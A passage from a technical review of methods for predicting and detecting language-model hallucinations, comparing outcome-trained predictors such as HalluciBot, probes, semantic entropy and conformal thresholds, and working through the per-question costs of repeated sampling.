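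A predictor like this might learn only which questions are hard for models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On the trivia test, only model A answered 650 of the questions correctly, and only model B answered another 826 correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on the questions only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. Each predictor's scores therefore reflected something specific to its own model, but the gaps of 0.05 and 0.07 are small, and much of the score probably reflects general difficulty.

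Kadavath and colleagues also tested the entropy of 200 sampled answers per question. On a set of programming problems, its AUROC fell as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked. A count of right answers avoids this problem because it ignores how much the right answers vary.

### How HalluciBot works

HalluciBot makes its predictions without access to the language model. Watson and colleagues took 369,837 questions from 13 public datasets and had GPT-3.5 reword each one five times. GPT-3.5 then answered each of the six versions once, which produced 2,219,022 answers for software to grade. The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text classifier with about 125 million parameters, to predict the grading outcome from the original question and a tag showing whether it came with a passage containing the answer, a list of options, or neither.

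The label it predicts is "yes" if at least one of the six answers was wrong and "no" otherwise, so one wrong answer counts the same as six. If each answer about Canada's capital has a 10% chance of being wrong, the question gets a "yes" with probability 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. For Tanzania, with an error rate of 0.5, the probability is 98%, and for Australia, with an error rate of 0.9, it is almost 100%. Even a perfect predictor of this label could barely distinguish Tanzania from Australia. Using more answers would make the three questions harder to tell apart, because with thirty answers even Canada would get a "yes" 96% of the time.

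Watson and colleagues also trained versions to predict the number of wrong answers, which is closer to the error rate. In the test set, 2,757 questions had exactly one wrong answer and 3,019 had six. The best version was right on 40.7% of test questions, while always predicting "none wrong" would have been right on 40.3%.

### Rewording compared with resampling

Watson and colleagues justified the rewordings by comparing them with six answers to the original wording.

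| | Six answers to one wording | One answer to each of six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers that are right | 67.9% | 63.9% |
| Questions with all six answers right | 56.4% | 44.3% |
| Questions with at least one right answer | 78.3% | 79.4% |

Rewording the questions raised the share with at least one wrong answer from 43.6% to 55.7%, but the share with no right answer fell only from 21.7% to 20.6%. Rewording therefore mostly exposed errors on questions that GPT-3.5 could already answer, and rarely produced a right answer to a question it had always got wrong.

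Some of the added errors may be correct answers to rewordings that changed the question. One science question asks what breaks down decaying plants in moist forests, but Watson and colleagues print a rewording that asks which type of forest these organisms live in. A correct answer to the rewording is marked wrong under the original answer key, and one such answer is enough to make the label "yes". HalluciBot also predicts the risk across a set of wordings, which can differ from the error rate on the wording a user typed.

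### HalluciBot's results

Watson and colleagues report an accuracy of 69.5% and an F1 score of 76.0% on 22,854 test questions. The correct label was "yes" for 59.3% of them. A program that always said "yes" would therefore have an accuracy of 59.3% and an F1 score of

2 × 0.593 × 1 / (0.593 + 1) = 74.4%

because its precision is 59.3% and its recall is 100%. HalluciBot's lead is a respectable 10 points in accuracy but under 2 points in F1. It got even that small lead by lowering the threshold for a "yes" from 0.5 to 0.341, which Watson and colleagues chose using separate validation questions. At 0.5, its F1 was 73.6%, below that of always saying "yes". At the lower threshold, its precision and recall imply that it flagged 83% of the "yes" questions, but also about half of the questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly all six times.

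The format tag accounts for part of this performance. Adding it raised accuracy from 64.1% to 73.0% on the validation questions and from 66.1% to 69.0% on the test questions. The tag alone helps predict errors because GPT-3.5 made at least one error on 31% of the questions with a passage, 53% of those with options and 67% of those with neither. It probably helped less on the test set because 94% of the test questions were multiple-choice, compared with 15% of the training questions. This difference may also help explain why accuracy was lower on the test questions (69.5%) than on the training questions (80%).

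HalluciBot can also choose among rewritten questions. Its verdict changed from "yes" to "no" for 51.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence of better answers because HalluciBot both picked the rewrites and judged them. For multiple-choice questions, Watson and colleagues also checked whether any of five answers matched the key. At least one matched for 92.9% of questions with ordinary rewriting, 95.7% when HalluciBot picked the best of several rewrites, and 90.2% when it guided only a single rewrite.

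Watson and colleagues do not compare HalluciBot with entropy, token probability or any other uncertainty score in the paper or its appendices. Their contrast between "the model's bias" and "empirical estimates" describes how the methods work, and they offer no evidence that HalluciBot detects errors better than these scores do. The comparison would have needed no new samples, because agreement among the six answers is an uncertainty score. They trained some versions of HalluciBot to predict whether the six answers would differ as well as whether any would be wrong. Test accuracy was almost the same with this extra task (68.7%) as without it (69.0%).

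### How much the question alone can predict

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a predictor can perform by recognising types of question. They represented each question using a text encoder with only 23 million parameters, then trained a classifier on these representations to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier never saw Llama's answers or internal states, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

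Some of this comes from topic, since a model may be good at science and poor at history, and some comes from format, since a model can guess the answer to a question with two options. Flawed answer keys also contribute. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader marks the correct answer "mathematics" wrong, and the classifier can learn that answers to questions about people's fields tend to be marked wrong.

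Seo and colleagues then removed questions with two options, or used different topics for the training and test questions. They compared the question-only classifier with a probe on Llama's hidden states and with a simple confidence score. To compute the score, they told the model to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for the first token of the answer. The table shows AUROC.

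| Questions | Question only | Probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Mintaka, no two-option questions and new topics | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Explain (long answers), original | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
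| Explain, new topics | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The probe did better than the confidence score on every original dataset. Once the shortcuts were removed, the confidence score did slightly better on all three short-answer datasets, while the probe still did better on long answers. A developer who tested both on familiar short-answer questions would have picked the probe, then found it no better than the confidence score when users asked about something new.

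Seo and colleagues call the use of such shortcuts "benchmark hacking", which is too harsh if users ask the same mix of questions as the benchmark. If a model is bad at history, flagging its history answers is reasonable. But the flag doesn't show which history answers are wrong, and it becomes misleading when the mix of questions changes. HalluciBot relies entirely on this kind of information because it takes only the question and its format as input.

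Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only AUROC from the probe's AUROC to estimate how much the probe's performance depends on information about its own model. On ParaRel, the difference is 0.06 for the original questions and 0.13 for new topics. This estimate is rough because information about the model overlaps with information from the question. AUROC also can't exceed 1, which leaves a probe little room to improve on a question-only score of 0.83.

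### A direct comparison with uncertainty scores

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) compared a trained predictor with uncertainty scores on the same questions. They trained models with reinforcement learning to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger model. The reward was +1 if the decision matched a label based on five graded answers and −1 if it didn't.

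The performance measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for questions a model can solve and questions it can't. On maths problems, the trained version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.80. Self-consistency among five answers scored 0.78, the lowest token probability in a single answer 0.76, and semantic entropy 0.75. Untrained methods that used only the question scored 0.57 at best.

The trained predictor did as well as scores that use the model's answers, which is impressive. However, it beat self-consistency by only 0.02, and its own score for this model and subject ranged from 0.80 to 0.85 across the paper. This isn't strong evidence that training on graded answers produces a more accurate detector, at least for maths.

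The definition of a solvable question also matters, because two outcome-based detectors can label the same question differently even if they start from identical grades. For maths, Yang and colleagues counted a question as solvable if any of the five answers was right. If a model had a 10% chance of answering correctly each time, as in the example of Australia's capital, the question would count as solvable 41% of the time. HalluciBot's rule would almost always label it as a hallucination risk.

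Training on one subject sometimes carried over to another. Qwen3-4B scored 0.78 on maths after training on science, nearly as high as after training on maths. But it scored 0.51 on science after training on maths, compared with 0.64 after training on science.

The predictors also learned more than how hard questions are in general. Yang and colleagues applied them to 722 programming problems, a subject they had not been trained on, and measured how often each model and an unrelated one, OLMoE, could solve each problem. After adjusting for OLMoE's success rate, the predictors' decisions still correlated with their own model's success rate (0.22 to 0.32). After adjusting for their own model's success rate, the correlation with OLMoE's was only 0.04 to 0.09.

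### When training on grades produces a consistency score

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what such a predictor learns. They trained ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. This format allows exact measurement without sampling. Accuracy on a question is the probability the model gives to the correct option, and consistency is

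consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy over the M options. A model that finds all the options equally likely has a consistency of 0, and one that always picks the same option has a consistency of 1.

If the questions about the capitals of Canada and Australia each had four options, the model's consistency would be 1 − 0.325/1.386 = 0.77 on both, but its accuracy would be 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other.

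For each model, the researchers trained a linear probe on the final internal state to predict the model's accuracy. They trained a small set of adjustments to the model's weights at the same time, minimising the squared difference between the probe's output and the model's accuracy. For testing, they held out about a tenth of the questions, from different categories than the training questions.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73, and the improvement held for every model and dataset. Yax and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from reading a probe instead of asking the model for a number. Consistency would be a tougher baseline, and it needs no graded answers.

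On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high for many questions on which the model reliably picked the same wrong option. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions. Across all ten models, confidence on the science and medical questions had an average correlation with accuracy 0.12 lower than with consistency.

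On arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to how similar the training and test questions were, since the arithmetic test category fell between the training categories, while a medical test category such as ophthalmology was a new topic.

Two further tests support this explanation. The confidence of predictors trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency when they were tested on science and medical questions. The researchers measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions. Predicted confidence tended to be closer to consistency and further from accuracy for questions at greater distances, with a correlation of 0.49.

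Training on grades can produce a consistency score if the predictor can tell how strongly a model favours an option but not whether that option is right. To minimise its squared error, such a predictor should predict the average accuracy of training questions with the same consistency. With two options and a favourite that is right 80% of the time, that average is 0.56 when the favourite has a probability of 0.6 and 0.74 when it has a probability of 0.9. Canada and Australia would both get 0.74. Training on grades therefore rescales consistency to match average accuracy but leaves the questions in the same order.

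Predictors trained on graded answers therefore differ less from uncertainty scores than one would expect from their training. On unfamiliar questions, such a predictor can still behave like an uncertainty score and give high confidence to errors that the model repeats. Grading helps most on questions close to the graded ones, where the predictor can learn that the model's most frequent answers tend to be wrong.

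The probes that Tan and colleagues trained had an average AUROC of 0.75 on repeated errors from a question set not used in training, so they must have picked up something besides consistency. The evidence therefore doesn't support Yax and colleagues' suggestion that errors a model makes with high consistency may be impossible to detect from inside it. The probes may have detected these errors because they had access to the model's answer, while Yax and colleagues' predictors were given only the question and its options. A correlation over all questions also doesn't show how well a predictor separates right from wrong answers at the same level of consistency. Measuring that would test more directly whether training on graded answers helps detect repeated errors.

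Consistency seems easier to learn than accuracy. In Yax and colleagues' experiments, predictors began to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. A probe placed halfway through the network instead of at the end still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. They tested only small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so the results might differ for larger models or open questions.

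### Whether correctness or entropy transfers better

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) had already found a similar pattern with a different method. It compared two kinds of linear probe on a model's hidden states. Accuracy probes were trained on graded answers, while semantic entropy probes were trained to predict the semantic entropy of the model's answers, which is measured by sampling and needs no answer key. The semantic entropy probes detected hallucinations better on tasks that neither kind had trained on, and also on long answers by Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B.

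The paper's explanation is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the hidden states contain more information about it than about whether an answer is true. The probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness, which supports this explanation. It also fits the finding that learned confidence follows consistency on distant topics. But a probe that perfectly predicted semantic entropy would also miss errors the model repeats, as semantic entropy does. Better average transfer therefore doesn't mean that a probe finds more of a model's confident errors.

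Later results are more mixed. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that probes trained on labelled hallucinations had an average AUROC of 0.88 across twelve model architectures on the HaluBench benchmark, while every method without labels, including semantic entropy probes, was close to guessing. On RAGTruth, which supplies documents, all the methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, with or without labels. Because the benefit of labels depended on the benchmark, neither result supports a general ranking of the methods.

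*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) gives more encouraging results for learning from grades. It trains small non-linear probes only on TriviaQA and tests them on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. Across three models, the new probes beat conventional correctness probes in five of six comparisons. The paper concludes that models contain a signal of correctness that transfers between datasets, and that a linear probe misses part of it. If so, some of the poor transfer in earlier studies came from the design of the probes. The five wins are over other probes trained on correctness, so they don't show that the new ones would also beat a semantic entropy probe.

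*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes a "Semantic Entropy Probe" trained on answers labelled correct or hallucinated. Despite its name, this probe is outcome-based by the definitions used here, so its results are not evidence about probes trained on entropy.

### Thresholds with an error guarantee

Conformal methods can produce lists of candidate answers, and they can also use graded answers to set a threshold on a risk score that guarantees a limit on the share of errors the detector misses. Suppose a developer wants to catch at least 90% of a model's wrong answers. The developer collects 99 wrong answers, sorts them by risk score, and then flags every new answer whose score is at least the tenth lowest of those 99.

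If a new wrong answer comes from the same source as those 99, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It goes undetected only if it ranks among the lowest ten, so the chance of missing it is at most 10%. In general, with n graded errors and an acceptable miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

The guarantee doesn't require a good risk score, but a bad one leads to many false alarms. If 30% of a model's errors are repeated in every sample, and an agreement score gives these errors the lowest possible risk, zero, the tenth lowest of 99 scores will almost certainly be zero too. The detector will then meet the guarantee by flagging every answer, right or wrong.

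The guarantee also requires the graded and new answers to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds when a developer draws both at random from the same stream of questions. If only 5% of the graded errors were repeated ones, the threshold would be above zero. If users then moved to a topic on which 30% of the errors were repeated, the detector would miss at least 30% of wrong answers rather than the 10% the guarantee allows. The developer could not detect this from the scores alone, because a rise in unanimous answers looks like an improvement.

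When a detector catches 90% of wrong answers, the percentage of right answers among those users see still depends on how often the model is wrong and how many right answers the detector flags, so it may not be 90%.

A reference set of hallucination-free answers, like the one Villani and colleagues use, can limit false alarms instead. If a detector flags answers whose average entropy is higher than that of 95% of the reference set, it will flag about 5% of new hallucination-free answers, as long as they resemble those in the set. This threshold doesn't limit how many errors the detector misses.

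### What an outcome-based estimate measures

An outcome-based estimate describes one model's error rate on questions like the graded ones, as judged by a particular grader. It can be wrong if the model, the kind of question, or the grader changes.

Yang and colleagues tested what happens when a predictor is used with a model it wasn't trained for. A predictor trained for Qwen3-1.7B selected a share of problems to attempt that was within 0.3 percentage points of that model's accuracy. When they paired the same model with a predictor trained for Qwen3-8B, the share was 11 points too high. HalluciBot's labels likewise describe a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so a developer who wants the same kind of estimate for a newer model has to collect and grade new answers.

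A change in the questions can affect every method described here. It lowered the AUROC of Kadavath and colleagues' predictor, removed the probe's advantage in Seo and colleagues' tests, and can break a conformal guarantee. The effect is hard to notice in use because a predictor returns a number for unfamiliar questions as well as familiar ones.

A predictor trained on graded answers also learns the mistakes in the answer key. If the key gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the predictor would learn to approve "Sydney" and flag "Canberra" as false. A test that used the same key would count both decisions as correct.

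## Cost studies: what repeated sampling buys

Most of the cost of a predictor trained on graded answers comes before anyone uses it, while a score based on repeated samples costs money on every question. Which is cheaper depends on how many questions users ask, how long the answers are, and how often the model changes.

### What each score costs per question

A log-probability score adds almost no computation, because the model computes token probabilities in the same pass that writes the answer. P(True) adds a second pass, in which the model takes its answer as input and produces one token. Semantic entropy requires generating several more full answers and then comparing their meanings. Ten answers make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and testing entailment in both directions takes 90 checks.

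Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. Ten answers therefore need at most 90 checks, when they all differ in meaning, and only 9 comparisons, or 18 checks, when they all mean the same thing.

Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, timed these scores on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions. The table shows how much time each score added to ordinary answering. Token clustering is their own method.

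| Score | Added time |
|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.01% to 0.13% |
| Token clustering | 0.5% to 7% |
| P(True) | 7% to 40% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 62% to 221% |
| Semantic entropy with five extra answers | 187% to 480% |

Generating the extra answers took nearly all of the time that semantic entropy added. Semantic entropy took only slightly longer than an entropy score that used the same answers without grouping them, so comparing meanings accounted for about 2% to 8% of the added time. The comparisons would cost more if a developer paid to use a large commercial model for them.

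### Reasoning makes each sample more expensive

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before a one-word answer, and every extra sample repeats that work. *TRACE* (2026) reports average reasoning lengths from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,773 in one experiment and 3,903 in another.

Commercial services charge by the token. The next table uses the October 2026 output prices listed in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) and leaves out the small charge for the input tokens of a short question.

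| Model | Price per million output tokens | Ten answers of 20 tokens | Ten answers of 3,000 tokens, including reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.60 | $0.0001 | $0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $10 | $0.002 | $0.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $0.01 | $1.50 |

Most of the money spent on repeatedly sampling a reasoning model pays for reasoning text, which an agreement score doesn't use because it compares only the final answers. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across the reasoning runs it examined.

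Repeated sampling can cost much more when the inputs are long. In *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (2026), models scored Japanese companies on environmental, social and governance matters. GPT-5.5 with reasoning cost about $0.85 per company, while three other models with reasoning off cost $0.15 combined. Ten more samples from GPT-5.5 would add about $8.50 per company.

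Developers can avoid part of this cost by caching, which lets a service reuse its processing of a prompt it has already read. If a model summarises a 20,000-token document ten more times, reading it each time costs a total of $0.40 at GPT-6.1 Sol's full rate, or $0.02 from the cache. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of writing the summaries or of any reasoning.

### How many graded answers an error rate needs

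Sampling is also the main running cost of measuring an error rate. If the true error rate on a question is e, the standard error of an estimate from n graded answers is

√(e(1 − e) / n)

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side. The table gives the width of that interval when the true rate is 0.5, and the chance of seeing no errors at all when it is 0.1.

| Graded answers | 95% interval at a true rate of 0.5 | Chance of no errors at a true rate of 0.1 |
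|---|---|---|
| 6 | ± 0.40 | 53% |
| 10 | ± 0.31 | 35% |
| 30 | ± 0.18 | 4% |
| 100 | ± 0.10 | 0.003% |
| 385 | ± 0.05 | practically zero |

Halving the interval takes four times as many answers. At $0.03 per answer, the price of 3,000 tokens from GPT-6.1 Sol, 385 answers to one question cost $11.55, excluding grading. Finding rare errors also takes many answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, a developer needs 29 answers if the error rate is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%.

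A training set for a predictor doesn't need this precision on each question. HalluciBot's six answers per question give a very rough error rate for each one, but much of the noise averages out over hundreds of thousands of questions. The same 385 graded answers that measure the error rate on one question to within 5 points can measure it on a whole topic just as precisely, if each answers a different, randomly chosen question. This is more useful to most developers than a precise error rate for one question.

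### Why entropy from a few samples is usually too low

In the example of Australia's capital, where the model says Sydney 90% of the time and Canberra 10%, the true entropy is 0.325 nats. If a detector draws two samples, they agree 82% of the time, giving an estimated entropy of 0, and differ 18% of the time, giving 0.693. The average estimate is 0.125, less than half the true value. With ten samples, the average rises to 0.267.

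The entropy estimate is low on average because meanings that don't appear in the sample add nothing to the sum. It also can't exceed log n for n samples, so ten samples give at most 2.30 nats, even when a model guesses evenly among 365 birthdays and the true entropy is 5.90 nats.

The shortfall wouldn't affect the AUROC if it were the same size on every question, but it is larger when a model has many rare answers. Small samples also produce ties. With two samples, discrete semantic entropy has only two possible values, so it can't rank questions that share a value.

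McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrowed a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If n samples contain k meanings, and f of those meanings appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the total number of meanings is

k × n / (n − f)

Suppose ten answers contain six meanings, which appear 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four meanings appear only once, so the estimated total is 6 × 10 / 6 = 10. A second formula adjusts the entropy using the estimated share of meanings seen, here 60%. It scales down the observed probabilities and gives more weight to meanings that a small sample could easily miss. This raises the entropy from 1.61 to 2.18.

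The Good–Turing formula divides by zero when all ten answers differ. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use the graph-based count of meanings. Otherwise, they use the larger of the two estimates. They tested this hybrid on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets, using semantic entropy from 100 samples as the best available stand-in for the true value. With ten samples, the hybrid had a smaller average squared error than the ordinary estimate in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Mistral-7B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73.

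More accurate entropy estimates also detected wrong answers somewhat better, but estimating the number of meanings worked better still. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that these scores "do not directly measure factual inaccuracy" and are better understood as indicators of diversity. If all ten samples are "Sydney", the Good–Turing formula gives an estimate of one meaning, and the corrected entropy is still zero.

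### Getting the same AUROC from fewer samples

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduced the number of samples with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives.

1. They use 200 ungraded training questions to learn how many different meanings a model's answers usually have.
2. For a new question, they draw an answer and update their belief about how the model divides its probability among meanings. The probability of each distinct answer sets a minimum for its meaning. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.6, the meaning "Paris" must have at least 0.6.
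3. They calculate the average entropy under this belief and how uncertain that figure is.
4. If it is still too uncertain, they draw another answer. Otherwise they stop.

Across three models and four question sets, the Bayesian estimate needed 59% as many samples as ordinary semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC. If ordinary semantic entropy used ten samples at $0.03 each, the saving would be about $0.12 per question. The advantage is largest when there are few samples. With two samples per question, the Bayesian estimate had an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for discrete semantic entropy. With five, the figures were 0.78 and 0.76.

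The method can even work with one sample, because entropy can't be high when one answer has a probability close to 1. However, it needs the probability of the whole answer, which many commercial services don't return. The stopping rule also draws the fewest samples for questions where the model strongly favours one answer. That is efficient for estimating entropy, but a confident error such as Sydney gets fewer samples than a question on which the model is unsure.

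For reasoning models, combining two kinds of score saves more sampling than refining one. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested three open models on 17 sets of questions. It averaged two scores, the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer and the confidence the model stated in those samples. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
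|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both, 2 samples | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both, 8 samples | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Using both scores with two samples worked better than using either score alone with eight. At $0.03 per answer, that costs $0.06 instead of $0.24, including the answer the user sees. Going from two samples to eight raised the combined score's AUROC by 0.04 in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere. Asking the model to judge its finished reasoning in a separate pass did about as well as asking for a confidence level along with the answer, but could require another long trace.

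### Scores that need only one answer

*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains probes to estimate semantic uncertainty from a model's hidden states. Training requires ten sampled answers per question, but the probes need no extra answers afterwards, which avoids almost all of the five- to tenfold increase in computation from repeated sampling. A probe can also use the hidden state from before the model starts to answer, so a developer could send a doubtful question elsewhere without first generating an answer. The probes were still less accurate than full sampling.

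Cao and colleagues' token clustering needs no extra samples at any stage. It sorts the model's vocabulary into 16,000 groups of related tokens, which took one to 34 minutes per model. For each token the model writes, the method adds up the probabilities of every token in the same group and any token that matches the start of the text that follows. The risk score is one minus the product of these sums. If a model answers "TV" with a probability of 0.4 but gives "television" 0.35, combining the two into 0.75 lowers the risk score from 60% to 25%.

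This method had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in all 18 pairings of model and question set, but the answers were short. It also needs the model's full token probabilities and its embeddings, which largely restricts it to open-weight models.

Long reasoning causes problems for single-pass scores. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that entropy averaged over a 602-token answer mostly reflected how predictable the ordinary wording was, because the few tokens that state the answer hardly affect the average. Measuring only the answer token didn't solve the problem. Even when one of Qwen2.5-7B's samples disagreed with the model's most common answer, the option chosen in that sample typically had a log-probability at least 20 nats above the next one, because the reasoning had already settled on it. Replacing sampling with a token score may therefore save money on short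 answers but lose the signal on long ones.

### What extra samples leave unchanged

More ungraded samples give a better estimate of how often a model produces each answer. If 90% of its answers are "Sydney", the standard error of that share is 0.095 with ten samples and 0.0095 with a thousand. Taking a hundred times as many samples reduces the standard error by a factor of ten but changes neither the model's error rate nor its bias.

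A majority vote over three answers shows this effect. It raises accuracy from 90% to 97% on the question about Canada's capital and lowers it from 10% to 3% on the Australian question. Average accuracy across the two questions is 50% with or without the vote.

Bahuguna found this pattern in real models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions about 64 times. Voting raised average accuracy from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Some of these drops were very small, but the largest was 47 points. Even where agreement was highest, Qwen's most common answer was right only 53% of the time and Llama's 29%. The questions were very hard for such small models, so these rates are a poor guide to how often voting would lower accuracy on easier ones.

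A larger study found no dependable benefit from voting. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They drew 25 samples per question from each model at each of two temperatures, 0.7 and 1.0, and tried five ways of combining them, including weighting answers by stated confidence. None consistently beat a single sample. Raising the temperature changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

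Accuracy on the expert questions was 5.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Those questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which includes only questions that leading models had failed, so an unusually high rate of shared errors is unsurprising. The other question sets are better evidence about ordinary use.

Pooling 125 answers from all five models gave no consistent gain either. On a set of maths problems, when several models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, which is much more overlap than Tan and colleagues found between two models' repeated errors on trivia and science questions. A second model may therefore be worth using on some subjects and not on others.

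These experiments test whether voting picks better answers, which is a different task from flagging bad ones. Extra samples did raise the AUROC of agreement for reasoning models, from 0.71 with two samples to 0.79 with eight in mathematics, because they reveal disagreement that two can miss. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which also reports polling experiments, suggests using agreement among models as a sign that a question needs further checking.

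### When a trained predictor becomes cheaper

A developer can estimate when a predictor becomes cheaper by dividing its preparation cost by the cost of sampling one question. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, or $0.01, and the developer makes these choices:

- People write an answer key for 5,000 questions at $1 each, which costs $5,000.
- The model answers each question six times, which costs $300.
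- Another model grades the 30,000 answers at $0.001 each, which costs $30.
- Running the finished predictor costs almost nothing.

The predictor costs $5,330 in total. Semantic entropy with ten extra answers costs $0.10 per question, so the predictor becomes cheaper after 53,300 questions. This break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Situation | Cost of preparing the predictor | Cost of sampling per question | Break-even point |
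|---|---|---|---|
| Ten extra answers of 1,000 tokens | $5,330 | $0.10 | 53,300 questions |
| Ten extra answers of 3,000 tokens | $5,930 | $0.30 | about 19,800 questions |
| One extra answer of 1,000 tokens | $5,330 | $0.01 | 533,000 questions |
| New model, same answer key, ten extra answers of 1,000 tokens | $330 | $0.10 | 3,300 questions |

Long reasoning favours the predictor, because sampling costs more as answers get longer, while the answer key costs the same. Cheaper sampling favours the uncertainty score. Token log-probability is almost free, so the predictor never saves money compared with it and is worth the extra cost only if it catches more errors.

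The last row matters most for a developer who changes models often. A new model or prompt requires fresh answers and grades, but the key remains usable while its facts stay current. A new topic also requires a new key. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions a month and the developer updates the model every month. Over a year, sampling costs $12,000, while the predictor costs $5,330 for the first month and $330 for each of the next eleven, or $8,960 in all. If the topics also change every quarter, the developer needs four keys, and the predictor's cost rises to $23,960.

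These figures don't include the graded answers a developer needs to set a threshold for an uncertainty score and check that the score works. A few hundred would usually be enough, but the developer has to collect new ones after the same changes in model, prompt or topic.
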